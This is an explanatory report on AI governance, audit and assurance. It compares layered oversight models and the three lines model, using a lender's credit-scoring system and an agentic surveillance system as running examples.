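# AI governance, audit and assurance: layered models of internal and external oversight

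## What do governance, audit and assurance of AI mean?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) share the work of keeping it safe and lawful with outsiders who check on them. Inside a company, managers set rules for AI systems, staff test the systems, and a board answers for the result. Auditors, customers and regulators look for evidence that what the company tells them is true. Layered models of oversight divide this work among these groups in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The basic terms in these models are governance, audit and assurance, and writers on AI use each in more than one sense.

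Suppose a lender uses AI to predict which borrowers will repay. Governance begins when its risk committee decides that the system may misjudge at most 5 in every 100 loans and puts a named manager in charge of that limit, who must withdraw the system if it goes over. In an audit, a tester runs the system on 2,000 past loans whose outcomes are known, finds 84 wrong predictions and reports an error rate of 4.2%, which is inside the limit. The report provides assurance if it gives a regulator, or a bank that is thinking of buying the lender's loans, some grounds to rely on the system without repeating the test.

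Many writers define governance broadly. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) includes laws, regulations, institutions and norms. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, is broader still and includes every means by which governments, developers, buyers or users shape and control AI. In this report, AI governance means only the rules, roles and decisions by which an organisation directs and controls its own AI systems. Rules that a state imposes are regulation. Separate terms are useful because anyone designing a layered model has to decide which duties fall on the company and which on the state, and using one word for both would obscure that decision.

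### Parties, criteria and evidence

Assurance came to AI from accountancy, where it has a formal definition. The international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in some piece of information. The engagement involves at least three parties: the responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination; the practitioner, who examines it; and the intended users, who will rely on the conclusion. In the example, these are the lender, the tester, and the regulator or the bank.

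The responsible party may be one of the users but not the only one, so a test that a company commissions purely for its own information normally falls outside the definition. The other users may belong to the same organisation as the responsible party. In the IAASB's example, a supervisory board wants assurance about what the executive board has told it. This is one reason why internal audit, a unit that reports to the board on whether controls work, can also provide assurance.

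Criteria are the standards, laws, policies or thresholds against which the practitioner judges the findings. The IAASB wants them to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would get similar results. Vague expectations such as "the system should be fair" do not qualify, because a practitioner cannot measure fairness until somebody has defined it and decided how much unfairness is acceptable.

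The choice of criteria can determine an audit's result before testing begins. In the IAASB's illustration, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, so the two could disagree about the same company. The lender's limit has a similar weakness. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 loans went to people under 25, and that 18 of the 84 errors were in those loans. The error rate for the young borrowers is 9%, against less than 4% for everybody else, yet the system still passes. The audit is correct, but a regulator concerned with equal treatment would learn very little from it because the criteria are incomplete for that purpose.

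The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. In general, practitioners should give more weight to what they observe themselves than to what staff tell them, and more to a record made at the time than to a later recollection. A conclusion about a process covers only the period that the practitioner examined. This limit matters for AI because, as Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, developers regularly retrain AI services after release. A system for scoring borrowers that passed in March may therefore have changed by June.

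### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, and neither provides certainty. The levels differ in engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong in a way that could change a user's decision. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, stating that "in our opinion" the claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. Both quotations come from sample wording by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

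Both grades use the same criteria and the same threshold for a material error, but they require different amounts of work. Sample size is the easiest part of that work to quantify. Suppose the lender's system really misjudges 8% of loans. A practitioner who tests a random 100 of them has about an 18% chance of finding five errors or fewer, and so of passing a system that ought to fail. With 2,000 loans, the chance of passing it is below one in a million. In a real engagement, the practitioner can also draw a skewed sample, accept a false record or use poor judgement, and for reasons like these even reasonable assurance is less than absolute.

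Limited assurance covers a wide range. According to the IAASB, it must at least raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, and at the top of the range it comes close to reasonable assurance. Two reports with the same wording can therefore justify quite different levels of confidence. ICAEW compares the half-year review of a company's accounts with limited assurance on a carbon footprint. An auditor can do the half-year review mostly by asking questions and comparing figures, because the auditor already knows from the annual audit how the company keeps its books. A carbon footprint may come from one employee's spreadsheet that has no such audit history, so the same light procedures justify much less confidence. Most claims about AI systems probably resemble the carbon footprint in this respect.

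The IAASB also does not allow a practitioner to switch from a reasonable to a limited assurance engagement just because they cannot get enough evidence. Otherwise, a company could get a milder report by withholding its records. Two levels of assurance may be too few for the companies that build the most capable AI, and a January 2026 proposal has four, called AI Assurance Levels.

### First, second and third parties

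Product standards use another way of counting parties. BSI, the British standards body, describes conformity assessment as demonstrating whether something meets specified requirements, and notes that a first, second or third party may do the checking. A first party checks its own product. A second party checks something it buys or uses, as when the bank sends its own analysts to test the lender's system. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, ask for a third-party auditor who is outside the relationship between customer and supplier and has no conflict of interest with the audited organisation.

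These numbers do not match the three parties to an assurance engagement. A practitioner employed by the lender is still a first party in product standards. Some writers on AI also use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for anybody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face would include a colleague from another department.

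The case for a third party rests on differences in information and incentives. The lender can look up its system's error rate, which the bank cannot do, and gets a better price for its loans if the rate looks low. More generally, people deciding whether to rely on an AI system often lack the information or expertise to test the maker's claims. The CDEI distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, since people may trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse a good one. Assurance aims to base trust on evidence. The CDEI concluded that first- and second-party assurance will in many cases be insufficient because everyone in the supply chain has business interests. It also saw a risk that companies would commission checks only on the matters most visible to the public, protecting their reputation without dealing with the larger risks.

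An external auditor has less stake in the result than the company does, but still has to get information from the company. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identifies lack of access to information as one of the main barriers facing assurance firms. Companies may withhold material to protect commercial confidentiality, because they fear that sharing too much would put their security at risk, or because they do not appreciate the risks of their own systems. An auditor paid by the company can also acquire a stake in the result, so auditor independence needs its own rules.

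### The dispute over audit and assurance

Accountants are supposed to avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports that fall short of assurance. AI has had no comparable rule. In 2024, Lam and colleagues described AI auditing as an industry without agreed standards or official certification bodies, in which people apply "audit" to anything from a journalist's investigation to a company's private tests before release. Ema and colleagues found that people who discuss AI audits often misunderstand one another because they start from different assumptions, for instance about whether an audit covers the training data or only the finished system. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warns that without a shared understanding of auditing, a claim that a system has been audited is hard to verify and may give a false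 sense of security.

The UK government treats assurance as a broader term than audit. Its 2024 guidance lists bias audits and compliance audits as assurance techniques, alongside risk assessment, impact assessment, conformity assessment and formal verification (using mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement). Bias audits look for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, and compliance audits review whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law. In 2025 the government likewise described auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession.

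Kim and colleagues distinguish more sharply between audit and assurance. In their account, audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to find what is wrong with it. Assurance evaluates a system's expected properties throughout its life cycle, covers both the process that produced it and its outcomes, and involves continuing work with the people responsible to reduce risks. They say they chose the word "assurance" because "audit" suggests punishment and compliance, and they want evaluation to aim at improvement. But they also call audits one major element of assurance, so their view of how the two are nested is closer to the UK government's than this contrast suggests.

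The contrast does not fit existing practice very well. Ema and colleagues reported in 2023 that Japan had no law requiring an audit specifically of AI, and that audits of AI systems were voluntary unless the system fell within some other statutory audit, for example because a company used it to prepare its accounts. Auditors also routinely examine processes. The accountancy analogy is a problem too, because the IAASB separates advisory work from assurance, and continuing help with reducing risks seems much like advice. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. Those trials help show whether the method is usable, but they cannot settle what it should be called.

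Lam and colleagues propose "assurance audits". Their model, the criterion audit, is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other fixed set of norms. The criteria and at least part of the result must be public, and the auditors must be trained and accredited. The auditor first establishes what the system is and does, then reviews documents that the company submits, verifies that the evidence is true, publishes a report with a finding on each criterion, and certifies the outcome. Because the result is a pass or a fail, Lam and colleagues distinguish an audit from a risk assessment, which ends in an open-ended list of concerns.

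Lam and colleagues developed the model for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits must at least analyze disparate impact by comparing the rates at which a tool selects candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment because the figures alone can mislead. If recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, for example, an analysis that ignores the page order may miss the bias that matters. Under the added criteria, the company must make someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties, and show that the person carried them out before the audit. Passing such an audit therefore requires more than the law does. The proposal comes from people at BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits.

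In the model, Lam and colleagues prefer that the company run the tests and the auditor verify them, because they think auditors who do their own testing lose the distance to judge it. This choice is open to question. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may better prevent rubber-stamping, and the IAASB also ranks evidence more highly when the practitioner obtains it directly. Both approaches are audits, since somebody examines the system against stated criteria and reports a finding.

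From here on, an audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. An external audit is one done by a body outside the organisation, whoever commissions it. Lam and colleagues would class an outside contractor without firm safeguards against conflicts of interest as internal. Here the contractor's audit counts as external, and its independence is a separate question. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true, given to people who cannot check it themselves, and also the work that produces that confidence. Audit is thus one source of assurance among several, as in the UK government's usage. An audit can also fail to provide assurance, as when a bank is given the lender's figure of 4.2% but has no reason to believe the tester.

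## Which layered models have been proposed, and what do they separate?

Since 2017, researchers have published at least five general models that divide the oversight of AI into layers. Some models sort rules, some sort the people who check, and some sort the things that somebody has to control. A practical way to test any of them is to ask who may stop an AI system, and on what evidence. Few of the general models are as specific about this as the lender's rule, under which the named manager must withdraw the system if it misjudges more than 5 loans in every 100.

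### Gasser and Almeida's kinds of rule

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017), by Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, is the oldest of the five. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues describe its three layers in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022). The technical layer covers data governance, algorithm accountability and standards. The ethical layer covers criteria and principles, and the social and legal layer covers norms, regulation and legislation.

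All three can apply to a single decision. If the lender's system misjudges young borrowers more often than others, an anti-discrimination law may apply, a principle of fair treatment probably does, and a technical standard may set out how to compare error rates between age groups. The lender could follow the standard fully and still break the law, because comparing the error rates does not reduce the difference between them.

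These layers classify rules, not the people who apply them. A regulator, an external auditor and the lender's own testers could all work from the same technical standard. External oversight therefore has no layer of its own, although a law in the social and legal layer could create it. The power to stop a system has no layer of its own either. A law may give that power to a regulator and a standard may set the threshold, but a rule's layer does not show who acts when a system breaks the rule.

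Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, make a related criticism of layered models, including Gasser and Almeida's. They think it remains unclear how the layers interact in practice and how anyone could assess compliance consistently across them. They propose a rival model, but their criticism seems fair.

### Shneiderman's forms and levels of oversight

In a 2016 opinion article, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for independent oversight. Shneiderman's 2017 lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability*, illustrated three forms of independent oversight, which differ in when the overseer acts.

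Planning oversight comes before anyone uses the system. The lecture's examples include zoning boards and environmental impact statements. Shneiderman told the radio programme Science Friday, in *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, that a zoning board reviews the plans for a house before anyone builds it, and an inspector later inspects it and issues a certificate of occupancy. Continuous monitoring goes on while the system runs, and the lecture's example is the US Federal Reserve, which supervises banks. Retrospective analysis follows a failure, and the example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

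Each form gives the overseer different evidence and a different chance to prevent harm. A planning board would see the design of the lender's system and the plan for testing it, and could refuse permission before the first loan. A monitor would see error rates as they came in and could step in after a bad month. An investigator would have the fullest record of what went wrong, but by then some borrowers would have lost their loans. An investigator may also lack the power to stop anything. The NTSB, for example, makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to ground an airliner.

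Shneiderman's 2017 lecture lists the degree of independence, subpoena power and powers to enforce recommendations as features of oversight. Subpoena power lets an overseer compel a company to hand over evidence, and enforcement powers let the overseer act on it. The lecture does not work out which body should have which power, but it separates the two, and later layered models often do not make this distinction.

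In 2020 Shneiderman sorted oversight by where it happens. The draft *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) links technical practices to reliable systems, management strategies to a culture of safety, and independent oversight to public trust. Shneiderman concedes there that the oversight structures "need much deeper discussions". In October, *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (Shneiderman, 2020) developed the scheme into 15 recommendations at the team, organisation and industry levels.

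A companion list, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020), sets out the recommendations for each level. Software teams should keep audit trails, adopt sound engineering workflows, verify and validate their systems, test for bias, and build interfaces that explain what the system is doing. Shneiderman compares an audit trail to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it lets analysts reconstruct near misses as well as failures. At the organisational level, managers should commit visibly to safety, hire and train people with safety in mind, get staff to report failures and near misses, set up internal review boards, and align the organisation with industry standards.

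At the industry level, Shneiderman proposes oversight from outside the company by government, accounting firms, insurers, campaign groups, and professional and research bodies. Accounting firms would audit AI projects as they now audit accounts. Insurers could require an AI system to meet certain conditions before they cover the company, as they have long done when insuring buildings.

The levels depend on one another. Suppose a corrupted file almost causes the lender's system to reject a whole batch of applicants, but an employee catches the mistake. The audit trail records what happened, the employee reports it as a near miss, and the review board changes the way the lender imports files. An external auditor can later check whether that change took place. If the team never kept a trail, the board has to rely on the employee's memory, and the auditor has even less evidence.

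The 2020 levels classify oversight by where the overseer sits, while the 2017 forms classify it by when the check happens, so the levels do not replace the forms. An internal review board can look at future plans as well as past problems, and an outsider can work before, during or after a system's use. A company with a strong review board and an annual external audit may still lack any outside check before release, a gap that someone using only the three levels could easily miss.

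Later accounts disagree about how many levels there are. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a January 2026 review, presents four, with government regulation as the fourth, but it also lists regulators among the independent overseers who make certification trustworthy. In Shneiderman's 15 recommendations, regulation is one item at the industry level. Putting regulators on the same level as insurers and campaign groups obscures a difference in their power to stop a system. An insurer can refuse cover and an auditor can refuse a clean report, but ordinarily only the state can order a company to switch a system off.

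Outsiders without legal powers can sometimes persuade companies to stop selling a system, but companies can resist their influence. Shneiderman credits the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, with influencing leading technology companies' decisions in spring 2020 to stop selling facial recognition to the police. The group had evidence of racial and gender bias in the products, and the companies made their decisions amid a wider movement against police racism. Shneiderman's 15 recommendations neither specify who must stop a system nor set a threshold for stopping it.

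Shneiderman also reports objections to every level. Critics regard the team practices as luxuries that most software teams cannot afford. Sceptics expect managers' commitment to safety to fade under pressure from budgets and competitors. Shneiderman replies that companies can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight. But this relies on the industry level, where the objection is that industry leaders often dominate professional organisations and may push for weaker standards. Shneiderman offers the recommendations, which have not been validated, to provoke discussion that might lead to validated practices.

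Who should carry out external oversight remains an open question. *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), from the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), reports that a team from six countries proposed independent AI audits. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), Shneiderman asks whether the United States should have an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for algorithms, or whether existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration could do the job. Accounting firms and insurers appear again as possible overseers.

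### The hourglass

Mäntymäki and colleagues at the University of Turku wrote for organisations that have to apply laws and ethical principles in their daily work. Their hourglass model puts the organisation's environment at the top, the organisation in the middle and the AI system at the bottom. Requirements flow down from one layer to the next. The organisation is the narrow part because somebody has to translate the laws and principles into processes that staff can follow.

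The environment contains three kinds of requirement, roughly from most to least binding: law, principles and guidelines, and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. When the model appeared, Mäntymäki and colleagues found no studies of how aware citizens and consumers were of AI governance, and described investors' awareness as limited.

At the organisational layer, managers have two jobs. Strategic alignment means deciding what the organisation wants from AI and fitting this to its wider strategy. Value alignment means stating the organisation's values and how much risk it will tolerate. The model includes risk tolerance because requirements conflict, for instance when a more efficient system would need more personal data.

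Designers and developers do most of the work at the system layer, which has eight components:

- the AI system as a whole
- its algorithms
- data operations
- risk and impacts
- transparency, explainability and contestability (whether people can challenge a result)
- accountability and ownership
- development and operations
- compliance

The components break down into more than 60 tasks, from design through verification and deployment to monitoring. Six components involve work at every stage. The work on accountability and on organising development falls mostly at the design stage, since a company should decide who owns a system before building it.

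The lender example shows how one requirement passes down through the layers. The European Union's AI Act requires representative training data for high-risk systems. Suppose the lender operates in the EU and its lawyers find that the rule covers its credit scoring. "Representative" is too vague for a tester to use, so the risk committee decides that the records must include enough borrowers of every age for a reliable test. The committee also adds its own limit, that the system may not misjudge more than 6% of loans in any age group.

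The data team then checks where the loan records came from and how many belong to borrowers under 25. It also looks for proxies, which are data that stand in for something else. For example, the length of a credit history may stand in for age. Before anyone approves the algorithm, a tester measures the errors for each age group. The overall rate is 4.2%, as before, but the rate for borrowers under 25 is 9%, so a system that passed under the old limit now fails. If the developers fix it and the lender releases it, monitoring repeats the measurement on new loans.

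Some requirements, such as a legal duty to document a system, can skip the middle of the hourglass and apply to the system directly. Information also has to travel upwards, so that managers can keep an overview of all the organisation's AI systems. The lender's managers might learn from the failed test that another of their products relies on the same records. Another arrow runs from the organisation up to the environment, for communication with stakeholders and attempts to influence the rules. Companies do lobby, but this arrow fits awkwardly with the definition of the environment as forces that the organisation cannot directly influence.

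The translation in the middle is both the most useful part of the hourglass and the most vulnerable. If the risk committee had set the limit for each age group at 10%, the same system would have passed. An outsider who wanted to know whether the lender took the law seriously would need to examine that choice, but the model gives outsiders no distinct role in doing so. They appear in the environment as a source of requirements. The organisation handles compliance assessment and monitoring itself, and sends communication and engagement back up. It could include an external audit under either heading, but the three layers do not require one.

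The hourglass model partly addresses how an organisation decides to stop an AI system. Its accountability component covers decision rights and includes a head of AI, an owner for each system and an owner for each algorithm. Algorithm approval is a separate task, which suggests that somebody can withhold it. The evidence for stopping a system would come from verification, monitoring and regular health checks. The threshold depends on how much risk the organisation's managers will tolerate, so two lenders using the model could withdraw their systems at quite different points.

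Mäntymäki and colleagues call their account an overview that needs further work before organisations can use it. They describe their treatment of how the layers affect one another as an initial sketch, and ask for case studies because work in the field is still mostly conceptual. They developed the model with industry partners and tested it with one large Finnish financial company, which is some evidence that a company can use it but not that it prevents harm. They checked it against the European Commission's proposed AI Act before the final text was agreed, so anyone using it for compliance now would need to repeat that check.

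### Agarwal and Nene's route from law to certificate

Agarwal and Nene address how to translate a broad legal requirement into something a tester can check, which the hourglass model leaves to each organisation. They want public bodies and professional communities to do most of this work once, for everyone. They use "AI governance" to mean laws, standards, assessment and certification, and expressly exclude a company's internal policies.

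One proposed framework has five layers. Governments and international organisations write the laws in the first. Standards organisations are responsible for the second, which contains the standards, and the third, which contains procedures for assessing systems against them. Academics, researchers and industry build the tools and metrics in the fourth. Developers and auditors carry out the fifth, certification.

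Each layer is more specific than the one above it. A law may require AI systems to be fair, and a standard then defines the requirements for fairness. A procedure describes how to test each requirement, a software tool calculates the result, and a certificate records that the system has met the criteria. Governments provide external oversight at the top layer, and auditors provide it at the fifth and bottom layer. But the fifth layer also allows developers to certify themselves, which Agarwal and Nene consider insufficient for accountability without some outside oversight.

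The five-layer framework was applied to fairness and to the reporting of AI incidents. In the fairness analysis, there was plenty of material in the upper layers and free software for the fourth, but there were few certification schemes. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre had a national fairness standard, but it covered only tabular data and systems trained on labelled examples, and a testing tool was still in development. The incident-reporting analysis showed gaps in all five layers. The EU had some reporting duties for high-risk systems, but no accepted standard defined an incident. Two public databases used different definitions and relied on manual entry.

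Agarwal and Nene say that these case studies validate the framework. The studies show that it can help locate a gap, such as when a country has a fairness law but no agreed test, but not that filling the gap makes AI systems fairer. The case studies are also not fully independent of Agarwal and Nene, since the Fairness Score used in the Indian standard comes from Agarwal's earlier work.

The framework handles evidence better than enforcement. Its middle layers are meant to produce results that different testers could reproduce, but nobody in the five layers has explicit power to withdraw a system that fails. Refusing a certificate would stop the lender only if the law required one to use the system. Otherwise the lender could keep using the system without one, though its reputation might suffer.

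Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that small companies may lack the money and expertise for detailed standards and certification, so they suggest subsidies and simpler tools. They also warn that weak enforcement and inconsistent standards could make the framework less effective. The layers need coordination, but they doubt that a single regulator could provide it, because certificates for medical systems and telephone networks would have to cover different things. They prefer cooperation between existing bodies, which leaves open who decides when those bodies disagree.

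### Council, officers, engineers and outsiders

The most recent of the models deals directly with halting a system. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book released as a preprint in October 2026, are concerned especially with AI agents, which can act as well as give answers. They divide the institutions of oversight into four layers according to what each may decide:

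- A board or governance council sets how much risk the organisation accepts and how far each kind of agent may act without a person.
- An AI governance officer and the people responsible for particular functions turn those decisions into detailed policies.
- Engineers and operations staff build the controls, run them and keep the records.
- Regulators, auditors and the people whom a decision affects form the external layer. They do not run the controls, but they can reach them through the records.

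The first three layers each have a role in stopping a system. The council approves the conditions for a "breaker", a control that halts an agent automatically, and decides who holds the kill switch. The officer sets budgets of steps, money, time and scope for each type of task. Engineers make sure that the breaker trips when it should, that the system records its state, and that somebody can undo reversible actions. Every trip goes to the council, with evidence such as an overspent budget or, in the paper's surveillance example, a sudden rise in the number of people one camera flags to the police.

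Darapaneni and colleagues also use that case to illustrate their argument about outsiders. A city of 12 million people has 100,000 cameras and an AI agent that issues penalty notices, suspends transit passes and flags people to the police without human review. The agent sends a notice to a resident who was not at the scene. Darapaneni and colleagues list eight things that the records should show: why the system acted, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed afterwards. In their account, a face match scored above a set threshold, nobody had evaluated the model on the resident's group, and nobody approved the notice because the city had set the threshold for human review too high to catch it.

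If only the city can read this record, the resident can protest but cannot show what went wrong. With access, the resident can point to the missing evaluation, and a court or regulator can ask why the city allowed the agent to act alone. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore call the scheme "an internal control" without outside access and "accountability" with it.

Access is necessary, as they argue, but it is probably not enough. The engineers who run the system also produce the records, so an outsider who only reads them depends on what the engineers chose to log. The IAASB's ranking of evidence implies that auditors should put more trust in tests they run themselves. An outsider who finds a fault also needs some way to make the organisation respond. In their chart of responsibilities, the external layer is only informed about six of the seven control functions and consulted on the seventh,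 evaluation. Regulators may have legal powers to order a halt, but those come from outside the scheme. Shneiderman's 2017 proposal, which pairs subpoena powers with enforcement powers, covers this gap better.

Darapaneni and colleagues admit that no legal regime they examined requires most of these controls, and that no dashboard can directly measure the harm a control avoids. Their sample dashboard shows the time needed to reconstruct an action falling from 40 hours to half an hour over two years. They generated those figures from starting and target values they chose themselves, so the figures illustrate what an organisation might track but are not evidence that the scheme works.

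### What "layer" means

Mäntymäki and colleagues noticed early on that writers separated layers by different criteria. They read Gasser and Almeida's layers as different kinds of requirement, and Shneiderman's as levels at which people can act on a system. The two newer models give "layer" further meanings.

| Model | What the layers separate | Where external oversight sits |
|---|---|---|
| Gasser and Almeida | Kinds of norm: technical, ethical, social and legal | No layer of its own; a law could create it |
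| Shneiderman | Locations of the overseer: team, organisation, industry | The industry level |
| Hourglass, by Mäntymäki and colleagues | The object governed (the AI system) and the settings around it (organisation, environment) | In the environment, mainly as a source of requirements |
| Agarwal and Nene | Steps from a law to a certificate | Governments in the first layer, auditors in the fifth |
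| Darapaneni and colleagues | Institutions, by what each may decide | A fourth layer that reads the records |

A single work can use the word "layer" in more than one way. Besides their four institutional layers, Darapaneni and colleagues define eight layers of objects to govern, from source data and the model to the action and the new data it creates. They also keep an older architecture of five layers, from principles to measurement. Saying that an organisation "governs layer 3" could therefore refer to its engineers, its model or its processes.

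Technical standards fall in different layers depending on the model. A standard for measuring fairness belongs to the technical layer in Gasser and Almeida's model and to the second layer in Agarwal and Nene's. Shneiderman assigns alignment with standards to the organisation, while a voluntary standard would fit most naturally among the principles and guidelines in the hourglass model's environmental layer. If the lender tells a regulator that it has "covered the technical layer", the regulator cannot tell whether it has adopted a standard, tested a system or just hired engineers.

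A reader who treats the models as interchangeable could make a more serious mistake and conclude that the lender has external oversight when it only has external rules. Suppose the lender is subject to a credit law, has a code of ethics and follows a technical standard. All of Gasser and Almeida's layers then have something in them, and so does the environmental layer of the hourglass model. But if nobody outside the lender has ever examined the system, the industry level of Shneiderman's model would be empty.

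Other schemes have similar names but separate different things. The three lines model divides roles within one organisation, so its third line, internal audit, is not the same as Shneiderman's third level. The three-layered audit approach has separate audits for the company that provides a model, the model, and the products built on it. AI Assurance Levels are grades of confidence in an audit, and a higher grade does not mean that more groups did the checking.

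The models also differ in what happens when a layer fails. When the layers are separate checks, one can catch what another misses. If three independent checks each miss 1 fault in 10, only 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. But the layers of the hourglass model and of Agarwal and Nene's framework are largely steps in a chain, each using the result of the one before. If each of three steps passes on a requirement correctly 9 times in 10, the requirement arrives intact only about 73% of the time, and a fourth step would lower that further.

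Separate overseers do not guarantee independent checks. Darapaneni and colleagues, discussing technical defences against attacks on AI systems, point out that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only when the layers are independent. The same is true of human overseers. If a lender's testers, its internal auditors and an outside firm all rely on the same loan records, and those records leave out the applicants the lender turned away, all three can miss the same fault.

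## What are the layers inside a company supposed to do?

A regulator might doubt that the lender's testers and its internal auditors are two separate checks, because they work for the same company. The usual answer is the three lines model, which divides an organisation's people into those who run the work and manage its risks, those who help and challenge them, and internal auditors, who report to the board on both groups.

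Banks used the model long before anyone applied it to AI. It spread after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which risk management failures had helped cause. Protecht, which sells risk management software, traces the best-known version to guidance that European associations of risk managers and internal auditors published in 2010. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, adapted that guidance in 2013 and popularized the model worldwide.

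### The 2013 and 2020 versions

In the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), the first line is operational management, the people who own a risk, control it daily and fix what goes wrong. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security, whom management appoints to support and monitor the first. The third line is internal audit. At the lender, the first line includes the manager responsible for the 5% error limit. A risk officer in the second line might check each month that the manager has measured the error rate. An internal auditor would then check whether the risk officer does this and whether the figures are right.

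Second-line specialists can change the controls, so the IIA concluded that they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board. In 2013, the IIA did not count the board and senior management as lines, because the lines existed to serve them. External auditors and regulators could act as additional lines if their work was well coordinated, but the IIA expected them to gather less information about risk than the three internal lines.

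The IIA dropped the word "defense" in 2020, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection (IIA, 2020). A more important change for anyone designing oversight is that the lines became roles. These roles operate at the same time, and one team or even one person may combine them. Senior management also became part of the model.

| Role in the 2020 model | Main job | Answers to |
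|---|---|---|
| Governing body, usually a board | Decides how much risk to accept, gives management resources and oversees it | Stakeholders |
| First line (management) | Provides the product or service and manages its risks | Governing body, typically through the chief executive |
| Second line (management) | Gives expert support, monitors and challenges | Management, and in some organisations the governing body directly |
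| Third line (internal audit) | Gives independent assurance and advice | Governing body |
| External assurance providers | Add assurance that the law expects, or that management or the governing body requests | Depends on who wanted the work |

Internal audit's independence depends mostly on the board. Under the 2020 model, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who leads the internal auditors. It also approves and pays for the audit plan, and meets the chief audit executive without managers present. The IIA expects auditors to have unrestricted access to people, resources and data. They may not make management decisions or give assurance on work they recently ran. Assurance on such work has to come from a qualified third party.

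An internal auditor therefore cannot stop an AI system. If the lender's manager ignores an error rate of 6%, the auditor can report this to the board, which can replace the chief executive or order the manager to act. The threshold also comes from inside the company, because the board decides how much risk to accept.

The IIA published a new version of its Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, it is addressed primarily to boards and repeats that a chief audit executive who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same, with more guidance on coordination and overlapping duties. In its comments on the draft, the Society for Corporate Governance had asked the IIA to keep the model conceptual so that nobody would read it as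 prescriptive (Morrison, 2026, *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*). That flexibility makes the model easy to adopt but hard to test, since two companies can both follow it and have little in common.

### The three lines at an AI developer

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, credit Jonas Schuett with being among the first to argue that internal audit could cover organisational risks that model tests miss. A developer that wanted all three lines of defence could staff most of them by giving existing employees new duties.

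The first line begins with the research leads who run individual projects at a research laboratory, or the managers of individual products at a large technology company. They test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, and protect the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. Responsibility passes up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Two executives could share it, but then each might leave a problem to the other.

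The risk management and legal teams would form the second line, with a chief risk officer responsible for the whole process. Lawyers belong in this line if they only advise on a launch, but in the first line if they can decide whether it goes ahead. It may be better not to rely on safety, ethics and policy teams for the second line, even though they seem suited to it, because their members rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. In 2023, the risk teams at large technology companies dealt mostly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits. Few laboratories had a risk team, though OpenAI had recently created its Preparedness team.

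Internal audit would be the third line. Its staff could interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, and look for holes in the company's safety policy. They could also hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and check whether the first two lines had already found them. In 2023 the large technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, while most laboratories had no internal auditors. An ethics board could do some of this work, provided it was independent of management.

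Assigning risks in this way should close gaps in coverage. A gap can arise when nobody owns a risk, when two teams each think the other is dealing with it, or when the person responsible lacks the time or expertise. It is uncertain how often this happens at AI companies. Gaps probably contributed to some of the many moderate and severe failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, but there seem to be no public data on how many. Capable staff also matter a great deal, but a capable engineer may still assume that a risk is another team's job.

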